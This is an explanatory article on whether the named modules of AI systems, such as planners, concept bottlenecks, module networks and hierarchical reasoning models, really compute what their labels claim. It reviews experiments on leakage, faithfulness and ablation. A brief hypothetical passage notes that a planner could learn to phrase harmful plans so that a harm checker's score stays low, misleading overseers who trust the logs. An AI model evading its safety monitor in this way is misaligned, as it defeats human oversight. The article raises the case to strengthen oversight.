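# Does the modular design of an AI system show what each module computes?

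## What is claimed when a module is named for a job?

A module is a part of an AI system that its designers marked off from the rest. It has its own code or weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and defined inputs and outputs. Designers usually give a module a label, which is a name or short description that assigns it a job, such as "planner", "memory", "find" or "expert".

Engineers need to name modules so they can divide up work and discuss a large system. But when designers build a module to plan and call it the planner, people may infer that it does plan and that the system's planning happens there. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026), which takes the brain's specialised regions as a model for AI design, makes a similar inference when it argues that explicitly separating a system's functional components can make the system easier to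 interpret. Its example is Neural Module Networks, a 2016 design that assembles a network from parts with different jobs. Whether the inference is sound depends on how the parts came to do what they do and on exactly what someone means by the label.

### Hand-written modules and trained modules

People came to trust module labels in ordinary software, where a label on hand-written code can be false but can be checked against a specification and readable code. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, describes a program that takes a set of lines, rotates each one so that every word in turn comes first, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One version has five modules: Input, Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output and Master Control. Parnas treats a module as a "responsibility assignment". The team specifies every interface, including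 how characters are stored in memory, before anyone starts writing code. A tester can then run the Alphabetizing module alone and compare its output with the specification. If the order is wrong, someone can read the code and fix it.

Parnas also divided the same program another way, so that each module hid one design decision from the others. He observed that the two versions could conceivably be identical once assembled into running code. The boundaries between modules exist in the documents people use to write, change and understand the program, and a trained network comes with no such document for its weights.

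A neural network consists of many simple units, which researchers call neurons after the brain cells they loosely resemble. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training typically starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. Where a system has several trained modules, developers often use end-to-end training, which means that they adjust all the modules together to reduce error in the final output only. Nothing in that procedure compares a module's work with its label. If the part called the planner passes on numbers that the next part can turn into correct answers, the error falls, whether or not those numbers amount to a plan. (Developers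 can also train a module separately on examples of its named job. That gives the label more support, at least for inputs that resemble the examples.)

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts neural networks with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Developers of a neural network set the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm. They poorly understand the mechanisms that emerge from these ingredients and carry out the network's tasks.

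In 1976, long before today's networks, the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to show. McDermott suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. He was criticizing programs written by people, so anyone could read the loop. But there was no specification to check it against, because nobody has an account of understanding as precise as the definition of alphabetical order. A trained planner usually has neither a specification nor readable code.

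### Wiring and function can come apart

A system has architectural modularity if its design or wiring divides it into modules, whatever those modules turn out to do. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part serves one function and not others. A wiring diagram is enough to establish the architecture, but functional modules, according to *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine*, can be detected only in how the neurons behave.

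A network can have a modular architecture without much specialisation, even when the conditions favour it. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes an experiment that shows this, using a network of two modules with 25 neurons each. Each module received one image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if they were one of each. The modules could solve this by each recognising its own digit and passing the other module a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. *Q*, a standard index of how separate the wiring is, equals (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*) in this network. It is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear.

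With a tenth of the connections in place, *Q* is about 0.41, which Béna and Goodman regard as very modular. Networks in that range still showed only weak specialisation, which rose steeply only as *Q* came close to its maximum. The result held under three measures: how well a fresh network could read each digit from a single module's activity, how much accuracy fell when a module was disabled, and how strongly a module's activity correlated across inputs that shared a digit. A toy network gives little evidence of how often this happens in large systems, but it refutes the idea that separate wiring guarantees separate jobs.

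A network can also develop specialised parts that nobody designed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dobs and colleagues (2022) on an image-recognition network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The network split into two subnetworks, one specialised for faces and one for objects, although no designer had separated them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the separation is designed, and a learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. *RouterInterp* (2026) rightly describes this wiring as "enforced modularity", but the wiring alone does not show what each sub-network computes.

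Researchers find out what depends on a part by ablation, which means disabling or replacing the part and measuring what changes. Studies modelled on brain damage call this a lesion. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) ablates networks that run over many time steps by setting the chosen part of the activity to zero at every step, then scoring the network on its tasks again. Two ablations can show a double dissociation, in which one impairs task A but spares task B and the other does the reverse. Watching activity without intervening gives weaker evidence. A speedometer's needle closely tracks a car's speed, but studying it reveals little about what moves the car, a comparison Béna and Goodman borrow from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson.

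### Four claims in one label

An assistant might have three trained modules. The planner receives a user's request and returns a list of steps. The harm checker receives the steps and returns a number between 0 and 1. A final module receives the request, the steps and the number, and either carries out the steps or refuses. The developers trained all three modules end to end, on whether the final response was good. Someone who relies on the labels "planner" and "harm checker" may be making any of four claims.

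| Claim | For the planner | For the harm checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Use**: the system's output depends on the module | A different list of steps leads to different actions | A different number leads to different refusals |
| **Selectivity**: the module matters for its named function and much less for others | Without it, long tasks fail and one-step answers survive | Without it, harmful requests get through and harmless ones fare as before |
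| **Content**: the module computes the function its label names | It works out steps that lead to the goal | It estimates how much harm the steps would do |
| **Exclusivity**: nothing outside the module computes that function | No other part works out steps | No other part estimates harm |

A use claim can be false without anyone noticing. The final module also receives the request, and during training it may have learned to base its refusals on the request alone. The harm checker's number could then have no effect but still look sensible to an engineer watching it, high for requests about bombs and low for requests about birthday cakes. In that case the content claim might still be true.

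Selectivity fails if the final module also uses the checker's number for something else, such as estimating how complicated the plan is. Disabling the checker would then disrupt travel bookings as well as the handling of requests for bomb recipes. The choice of ablation also matters. Setting the number to zero does more than remove the checker, because zero means "harmless" in this system. Replacing the number with its average value, or with the number from an unrelated request, may give a different result.

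The content claim is that the module computes what its label says, and it is the hardest claim to establish. Suppose the checker's number rises whenever the steps contain words like "poison" or "explosive". If most harmful requests in the test set contain such words, the checker will pass a test of use and a test of selectivity. But it will also flag advice on storing rat poison out of a child's reach, and fail to flag a politely worded plan to empty somebody's bank account. Researchers can tell whether the checker estimates harm or detects words by testing it on harmless requests that contain such words and harmful requests that don't, but not by ablation on the original test set.

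Content claims also vary in how much they assert. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis and illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows a procedure, such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon. "It computes harm" is a claim at the computational level, and for many purposes that is enough. But tests cover a limited set of inputs, and a machine that looked up stored sums would match a real adder on every sum in its table and fail on any other. Someone who has to trust a module on unfamiliar inputs therefore has reason to ask about its algorithm too.

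People can easily assume, without saying so, that only the module named for a job does that job. But end-to-end training reduces error just as well when the planner leaves out dangerous steps as when the checker catches them, so the planner may also learn to estimate harm. This might add a layer of safety, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Disabling the checker may then change almost nothing, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the checker never detected harm. A planner that computes which steps score as harmful also has the information it needs to phrase a harmful plan so that its harm score stays low.

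### Criteria from the study of the mind

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI engineers did, and they had no design document to consult. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) proposed that some mental systems are modules. He declined to define the term strictly, and counted a system as a module if it was modular "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features in his account, including speed, automatic operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. Two of these features matter most for AI.

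A domain-specific system handles a narrow range of inputs or answers a narrow range of questions. An informationally encapsulated system cannot access information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works on its input. Fodor thought encapsulation was perhaps the most important aspect of modularity. The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal to a person who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently does not use the measurement.

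Fodor held that perception and language are modular in this sense and that general reasoning is not, because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on what to believe. By that argument a harm checker is an awkward candidate for a module. How much harm a plan would do can depend on who asked, which chemicals react and what happened last week. Designers can restrict what the checker receives, and they pay for it in cases the checker cannot judge. (A checker that is itself a large network can hold a good deal of knowledge inside its own boundary, which Fodor's definition allows.)

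The philosopher Peter Carruthers later dropped the encapsulation requirement, and *Modularity in cognition* (2006) proposes defining a module by functional specialisation alone. Two people can therefore agree that a system is modular but disagree about nearly everything that implies.

AI researchers often cite another criterion, separate modifiability, alongside Fodor's, though it is not on his list. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one factor that affects only the first part and another that affects only the second. Smulders and colleagues did this in 1995 with a task in which a digit indicated which hand should respond. They varied how legible the digit was and whether the response took one keystroke or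 three. They used scalp recordings to divide each reaction at the moment when activity over the motor cortex, which controls movement, began to favour one hand. A less legible digit added 34 milliseconds before that moment and about 1 after it, while the three-keystroke response added about 4 before it and 21 after.

Sternberg warns that failing to detect an effect does not show that the effect is absent, and this applies to any selectivity claim. In a similar experiment with six participants, a measured effect of 2.5 milliseconds was compatible with a true effect of 15 milliseconds. He also complains that people confuse processes, which unfold over time and belong in a flow chart, with processors, which are parts of a machine and belong in a circuit diagram. Calling a module a "planner" confuses the two, because it assigns an activity to one module when that activity might be happening in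 several modules or in none.

### Labels and oversight

Developers, auditors and regulators who oversee AI systems often use labels to decide where to look. Amodei argues that as long as developers do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Named modules seem to help because their names are offered as a description of those mechanisms. An overseer might log the harm checker's number and treat a log without warnings as a sign of safety, but the log is weak evidence if the final module doesn't use the number or if the number tracks vocabulary. An overseer might also remove the planner and report that the system can no longer plan, which would be wrong if another module also works out steps. Each of these mistakes rests on a different one of the four claims, so an overseer who has checked one claim may still be wrong about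 the other three.

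## Does a module's output match its name?

If a module computes what its name describes, people should be able to recognize that in its output. A planner, for example, should produce a list of steps. Researchers have checked several kinds of trained system and found that the outputs often don't match the names, even in systems that answer well.

### Right answers leave the job open

Suppose module A feeds module B, and the pair gives correct final answers. Choose any invertible function *h*, meaning one whose effect another function, its inverse, exactly undoes. Add *h* at the end of A and the inverse of *h* at the start of B. For every input *x*, the new pair gives the same answer as the old one:

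B(*h*⁻¹(*h*(A(*x*)))) = B(A(*x*))

Both pairs therefore score the same in end-to-end training.

A module labelled "Celsius thermometer" might feed an alarm that should ring above 30 °C. In the intended version, the thermometer outputs 35 on a hot day, and the alarm rings because 35 is more than 30. If *h* is the conversion to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, the thermometer outputs 95 on the same day and the alarm's threshold is 86. The alarm rings on exactly the same days in both versions, but an engineer who trusts the label will think the room is at 95 °C.

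That engineer could recover the temperature by working out the formula. But the thermometer might instead output 1 whenever the room is above 30 °C and 0 otherwise, with an alarm that rings on 1. The system still makes no mistakes, but nobody can recover the temperature from the output, because 31 °C and 45 °C both produce a 1. The "thermometer" now does the alarm's job of comparing the temperature with the threshold. If the engineer later wants the alarm to ring at 35 °C, no change to the alarm's settings will make it do so.

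Real networks have limits on what each module can compute, and training reaches some solutions more easily than others. So the argument shows that a mismatch is possible even when the final answers are right, but experiments have to show how often one occurs. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take images of two handwritten digits and output whether their sum is odd. The first module should identify the digits, and the second should work out the answer from them. But the answers will still be right if the first module outputs only whether each digit is odd or even. For the digits 0 to 4, with the correct rule built into the second module, they counted 64 wrong ways of reading the digits that fit the data perfectly. When the second module has to learn its rule as well, there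 are about 100,000 wrong combinations of reading and rule. These counts exclude reversible relabellings like the Fahrenheit case.

Bortolotti and colleagues found this problem in trained networks. They scored the networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it detects. Several designs scored 0.99 on the final answers, but none scored above 0.5 on the digits. How tightly the final answers constrain what a module computes depends on the task, however. When the task was to report the sum itself, a network trained without digit labels scored 0.98 on the sums and 0.99 on the digits. A module that confuses 3 with 5 gets sums wrong, but that confusion never changes whether a sum is odd.

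A mismatch can stay hidden until the inputs change. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A network could fit this data by subtracting the second digit's parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) from the first's. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that this rule gives −1 on the missing pairs, which is not a possible answer. The trained network scored 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labels for every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40, because the second module could still learn the wrong rule. Combining these labels with direct training on the correct rule raised it to 0.97. Bortolotti and colleagues also mention a more worrying case from autonomous driving, where a system can confuse pedestrians with red lights because the car has to stop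 for both.

### What the wiring does establish

A module cannot use an input if no path leads from that input to the module, however the developers trained it. In the digit experiments, each image passes through the reader separately, so the reader's output for the first digit cannot depend on the second image.

The guarantee covers only the input itself, not other data that vary with it. For example, a thermometer has no access to the time of day, but its readings rise in the afternoon, so a module that receives them could estimate the time. Similarly, a harm checker that receives only a planner's steps does not receive the user's request, but the steps may reveal most of it.

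Wiring can also limit how much information passes between modules. A connection that carries a single 0 or 1 transmits at most one bit per use. The limit doesn't determine what the bit means, as with the thermometer that outputs 1 for "ring the alarm."

### Modules called find, filter and count

Neural module networks assemble a different chain of modules for each question. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, a network might run the *find* module to locate the dogs, *filter* to keep the black ones, and *count* to count each set. If the two counts are equal, the sentence is true. The chain reads like an explanation of how the system reached its answer, but developers usually trained the modules only on final answers and checked the steps in between by looking at a few examples.

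*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) reports the first systematic test of these networks. The system receives two images and a sentence about them, and classifies the sentence as true or false. An object detector proposes boxes around things in the images, and the modules *find* and *filter* give each box a probability of being what the sentence mentions. The researchers supplied the correct chain of modules for every sentence, so a bad chain could not explain a bad output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have picked. The researchers call a module faithful if its outputs match those boxes, and they measured the match by F1.

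The network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, almost as many as a comparable model without named modules (71.7%). Its faithfulness score was 0.11. Perfect modules would have scored only 0.89, because the object detector did not always propose a suitable box. In one example, the network correctly rejected the sentence about black dogs even though *find* had missed a dog. The *find* module alone was doing the work of both *find* and *filter*.

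Subramanian and colleagues traced the mismatch to two aspects of the design. One was that the *count* module received visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, and processed them with its own small neural network. It could therefore learn to recognise the objects itself. Once it did, training on the final answer did little to improve *find*. In one case *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but *count* still produced the correct number, three.

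The other feature was the way language models represent words. The numbers that stand for "car" in the phrase "red car" also contain information about "red". So a *find* module that receives only the numbers for "car" can learn to pick out red cars, which makes *filter* redundant. The same information can cause errors. In one case, *find* should have picked out llamas but picked none of those in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating.

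To address these problems, Subramanian and colleagues replaced *count* with simpler versions that receive no visual features. They blanked out the other words before computing the representation of "car". They also trained *find* and *filter* beforehand on a different set of images with labelled boxes, which gave those modules direct feedback on their outputs.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
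|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* with visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with labelled boxes instead of blanking | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Removing the visual features more than doubled faithfulness, but a *count* module that only adds up probabilities still doesn't force *find* to choose the right boxes. If a picture contains three dogs, any three boxes give the right total. Even the best version reached only about half of the maximum faithfulness score, and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower. Faithfulness also varied greatly by object: *find* scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. A claim about what *find* computes may be roughly true for common objects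 and false for rare ones, so an audit that samples mostly common objects will overrate the module.

Supervising modules' outputs directly did not always lower accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues also built a network that answers questions about written passages, and measured how far each module's output was from the annotated one. Supervising some of the modules reduced this error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised the score for final answers, from 65.3 to 65.7. Adding a module that could extract an answer straight from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the other modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5.

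The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of question, which would give developers a reason to want them even if no one looks inside. On images, Subramanian and colleagues tested networks on longer chains of modules, chains with more filters and combinations absent from training, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On text, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, but it also gave the network extra information about the task, so the gain may not come from faithfulness itself.

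Other module networks have matched their labels better. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of systems that answer questions about images, describes one by Liu and colleagues whose modules mostly performed the functions they were named for when adapted to mark out regions of an image, though one module had become a preprocessing step for the others. According to the review, the remedies involve a trade-off, because simpler modules can do less and supervised ones need more annotation.

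### Named scores that carry other information

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept module takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores it on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". A second module predicts the species from those scores alone. People labelled the concepts in the training data, so developers can train each score directly against the labels for its concept. An expert can then read the scores and correct any that are wrong, which is called an intervention, before the second module predicts again.

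These models often predict their concepts with accuracies well above 90%, so in a direct comparison their outputs largely match their names. But the scores may also carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage.

A score can leak extra information because it can take any value between 0 and 1, while the concept is either present or absent. A concept module could give "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every blackbird. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the second module can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Joint training on concepts and species rewards this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other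 information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score labelled "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team because the name helps predict that the person is male.

Leakage matters most when someone intends to act on the scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model learns to detect signs of spread, it may encode them in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to tumour grade.

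Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a score with the true concept. Let *c* be the true value of the concept, *ĉ* the model's score and *y* the final label, such as the species. *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label, and *I*(*c*, *y*) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once *c* is known. The leakage of the score about the label is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

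If knowing whether a bird has black wings removes 10% of the uncertainty about its species, and knowing the score for black wings removes 25%, the leakage is 0.15.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data, with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and final accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. They then replaced all the scores with the true concept values, which should improve final accuracy or leave it unchanged. In one model, the second module did as well as a module trained on true values from the start. In the other, whose scores were not confined to the range from 0 to 1 and so could carry more information, the second module's accuracy was 30 percentage points below that benchmark. Leakage also grew when training put less weight on the concepts, when the list of concepts left out something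 the task needed, and when the second module was too simple to combine the concepts correctly.

The gap can be much larger on real images. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six models on PartImageNet, where 40 concepts have to distinguish 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no values of all 40 concepts got only about 12% of the classes right. Models that passed graded concept scores to the classifier got 71% to 75% right, with concept accuracies of 98% to 99%. Models that passed only yes-or-no values had the same concept accuracy but got 9% or 10% of the classes right. Most of the graded models' success must therefore come from information that the concept labels do not contain. This leakage was large even at high concept accuracy, which Alshami and colleagues suggest limits it.

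They also found reasons to doubt that the scores detect the named features at all. One test used artificial pictures of birds in which a single attribute had been swapped for another. All six models did worse than chance at detecting the new attribute, with success rates between 28% and 34%. This fits an explanation from earlier work, that the models memorise which attributes go with which species. A model of that kind in effect recognises the species first and fills in the attributes afterwards, much like the thermometer that outputs the alarm's decision. In another test, maps of the pixels that influenced each score put at most 17% of the influence on the named part in PartImageNet and 7% in a data set with smaller parts. (These shares depend on how researchers compute the maps, though they stayed low on both data sets with two other methods.)

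### Closing the leak, or living with it

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the second module separately, on the true concepts. This removes nearly all the leakage but can have a downside, as the PartImageNet results show. Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty instead. During training, a small extra network predicts each score from the true concept, and the model is penalized for whatever part of the score the concept doesn't predict.

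In one test by Almudévar and colleagues, models had to name an object's shape, and no concept covered a horizontal setting that was relevant to the answer. In a standard concept bottleneck model, the scores removed 28% of the uncertainty about that setting, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy on shapes fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop is not a defect, because it shows how much of the earlier accuracy came from unnamed information. That interpretation is right, but few developers would release a model with 24.9% accuracy.

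Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate to use. He proposes allowing leakage but keeping it separate from the concepts, and training the model to answer correctly when someone replaces all the concept scores with true values. He tested this on bird species with only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model without leakage, and its concept scores were about as good. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts that mattered most for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the non-leaky model.

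These results are good evidence that the named scores in the leaky model function as named. They also suggest that these scores do not fully explain the model's decisions, because the extra 26 percentage points come from unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but replies that a non-leaky model's concepts cannot fully explain the task either.

The harder objection is that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps, as Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A model can meet the conditions as closely as one likes, and a correction can still make its expected error arbitrarily large. The thermometer roughly illustrates how a correction can do harm. Suppose it always reads 2 degrees too high, and training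 has set the alarm at 32 so that it rings at a true 30. If someone corrects a reading of 33 to the true 31, the reading becomes more accurate, but the alarm fails to ring when it should.

Verghese and colleagues also found that training a model to handle a full set of corrections did not reliably keep corrections from increasing its error when people corrected only some of the concepts. People will usually correct only some, since a model may have hundreds. The researchers added a training penalty that applies whenever one more correction increases the error. With both kinds of training, corrections increased the error substantially less often and by substantially less, and the model stayed as accurate.

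Developers have begun to build language models this way too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a concept module just before the layer that chooses words. They built a library of over 33,000 named concepts to train it. The model also has unnamed concepts and a residual channel for information that no concept captures. In their experiments, models trained with more computing power relied more on concepts and less on the residual for each prediction. That is encouraging, but the named concepts are still only part of what determines the output.

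Leakage scores can mislead. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier they used to estimate it. A model can also score low because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, but the fourth predicts the label from the image instead of its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore adds a useful check by comparing a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept scores with its accuracy when it receives the true ones. If the second module uses what the concepts mean, it should be at least as accurate with the true values.

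## Does the system depend on a module for its named job?

When a module's output is a few thousand numbers with no agreed meaning, researchers can't directly compare it with the module's name. They can still test the use claim (that the system's output depends on the module). They can ablate the module in a trained system, or they can replace it with a generic network, train the new system from scratch and compare the scores.

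These two tests answer different questions. A generic network can learn the named job during training. If it scores as well as the original, the design did not need a separate module for that job, but the original system may still depend on the module it has. Researchers have applied both tests to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles.

### A slow planner and a fast worker

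*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 27 million weights with two main modules, inspired by brain regions that operate at different speeds. The high-level module is meant to do "slow, abstract planning", and the low-level module is meant to do fast, detailed computation. They are usually called the "planner" and the "worker". Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the same architecture and size. Before training, they differ only in how they are connected and when they run.

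Each module keeps a state, which is a set of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. Let *p* be the planner's state, *w* the worker's state and *x* the encoded puzzle. The two modules update their states as follows:

*w* ← Worker(*w*, *p*, *x*)

*p* ← Planner(*p*, *w*)

In the main experiments, the worker runs twice and then the planner runs once. This cycle happens twice, for a total of six updates. An output network then turns *p* into an answer. The puzzle reaches the planner only through the worker, and the worker's results reach the output only through the planner.

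An outer loop runs these six updates up to 16 times. In each round, which Wang and colleagues call a segment, HRM produces an answer and then carries both states into the next round. During training, they compare the answer with the correct one after every segment and adjust the weights, so HRM learns to improve on a partly finished answer.

With about 1,000 training puzzles for each task, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass solved almost none of the puzzles in either set.

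Wang and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that the two modules had taken on different roles. They measured how many directions each state varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the activity along one direction. If a state varies equally along 30 directions and not at all along the others, its ratio is 30. Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was about 90 for the planner and 30 for the worker. In an untrained copy, the ratios were about 41 and 42, so the difference came from training. Wang and colleagues compared this difference with the mouse brain, where higher areas also have higher ratios, but they stressed that their evidence was correlational. The planner's ratio could also be higher simply because the output network reads only the planner's state. That state has to hold a different answer for each puzzle, and a hundred different answers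 could by themselves spread it over many directions.

### Putting a plain network in their place

The organisation ARC Prize runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Each task gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM scored about 40% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported 32% on 100 hidden tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop rather large but within normal variation, and called the score impressive for such a small model.

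It then replaced the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same total size and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two did equally well with a single segment. HRM was ahead with more segments, but the gap narrowed at the highest segment counts. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

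The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Adding a second segment, which lets the model refine its answer once, raised the score by 13 points. Going from one segment to eight doubled the score on the public tasks. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The largest contribution therefore came from a training procedure that neither module's name refers to and that ARC Prize described as under-documented.

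Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's planner and doubled its worker from four layers to eight, keeping the total number of layers the same. The new model matched or slightly exceeded HRM's accuracy and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This supports the conclusion that HRM's performance does not require a separate planner. Ge and colleagues went further and concluded that the planner does not contribute significantly to performance, but the eight-layer worker may have learned to do whatever the planner did.

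### One network, then one state

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which seemed to show that HRM's planner and worker don't need to be separate networks. TRM keeps the two states but updates both with a single two-layer network. It raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 87.4% with less than a fifth of HRM's weights.

Jolicoeur-Martineau made several changes besides dropping the second module and tested them one at a time. TRM with two separate networks still scored 82.4%, so sharing one network accounted for only 5 points of the gain. A change in training mattered far more. HRM's training adjusts the weights as though only the last worker update and the last planner update had affected the answer. TRM's training adjusts them based on a full cycle of seven updates, and without that change TRM scored only 56.5%.

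Even the 5 points may have little to do with hierarchy. The version with two networks had twice as many weights, and in these experiments larger networks tended to memorise the small training set. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life (a grid of cells that changes by simple rules), and the two did almost equally well on arithmetic.

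But when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two *states* as well, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. This is the best evidence from the puzzle experiments that the split is useful, but it doesn't show that one half plans. She interprets *p* as the current answer, because the output network turns it into a filled-in grid, and *w* as working memory for improving that answer. A model with one state has to store both in the same place. Splitting the working memory further, for a total of seven states, also lowered accuracy, to 77.6%.

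Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) suggested another reason in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, a November paper on a single-state model. They noticed that TRM with one state gets nearly all its training puzzles right but does badly on new ones, a sign of memorisation. They argued that the second state helps by making memorisation harder. The answer state changes rarely, and everything the network computes has to pass through it to reach the output.

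They built the same obstacle without a second state. Their model, STRM, has one state of 512 numbers per cell. After each update, every number *s* moves part of the way towards the network's new output *o*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* · *o*

Each number has a fixed rate *a*, ranging from 1, which replaces the old value completely, to 1/49, which hardly changes it. The output network receives only the slower half of the numbers.

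| System | Networks | States | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| TRM with merged states | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| TRM, as retrained by Glass and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 88.3% |
| STRM | 1 | 1 | 92.1% |

The last two rows give scores from the best point in training, as the mean of two runs. The gap was wider at the end of training, when STRM scored 91.2% and TRM scored 77.3%. When Glass and colleagues set every rate to 1, which removes the averaging, STRM solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Using a single rate of 1/7 for all the numbers brought the test score back up to 81.9%.

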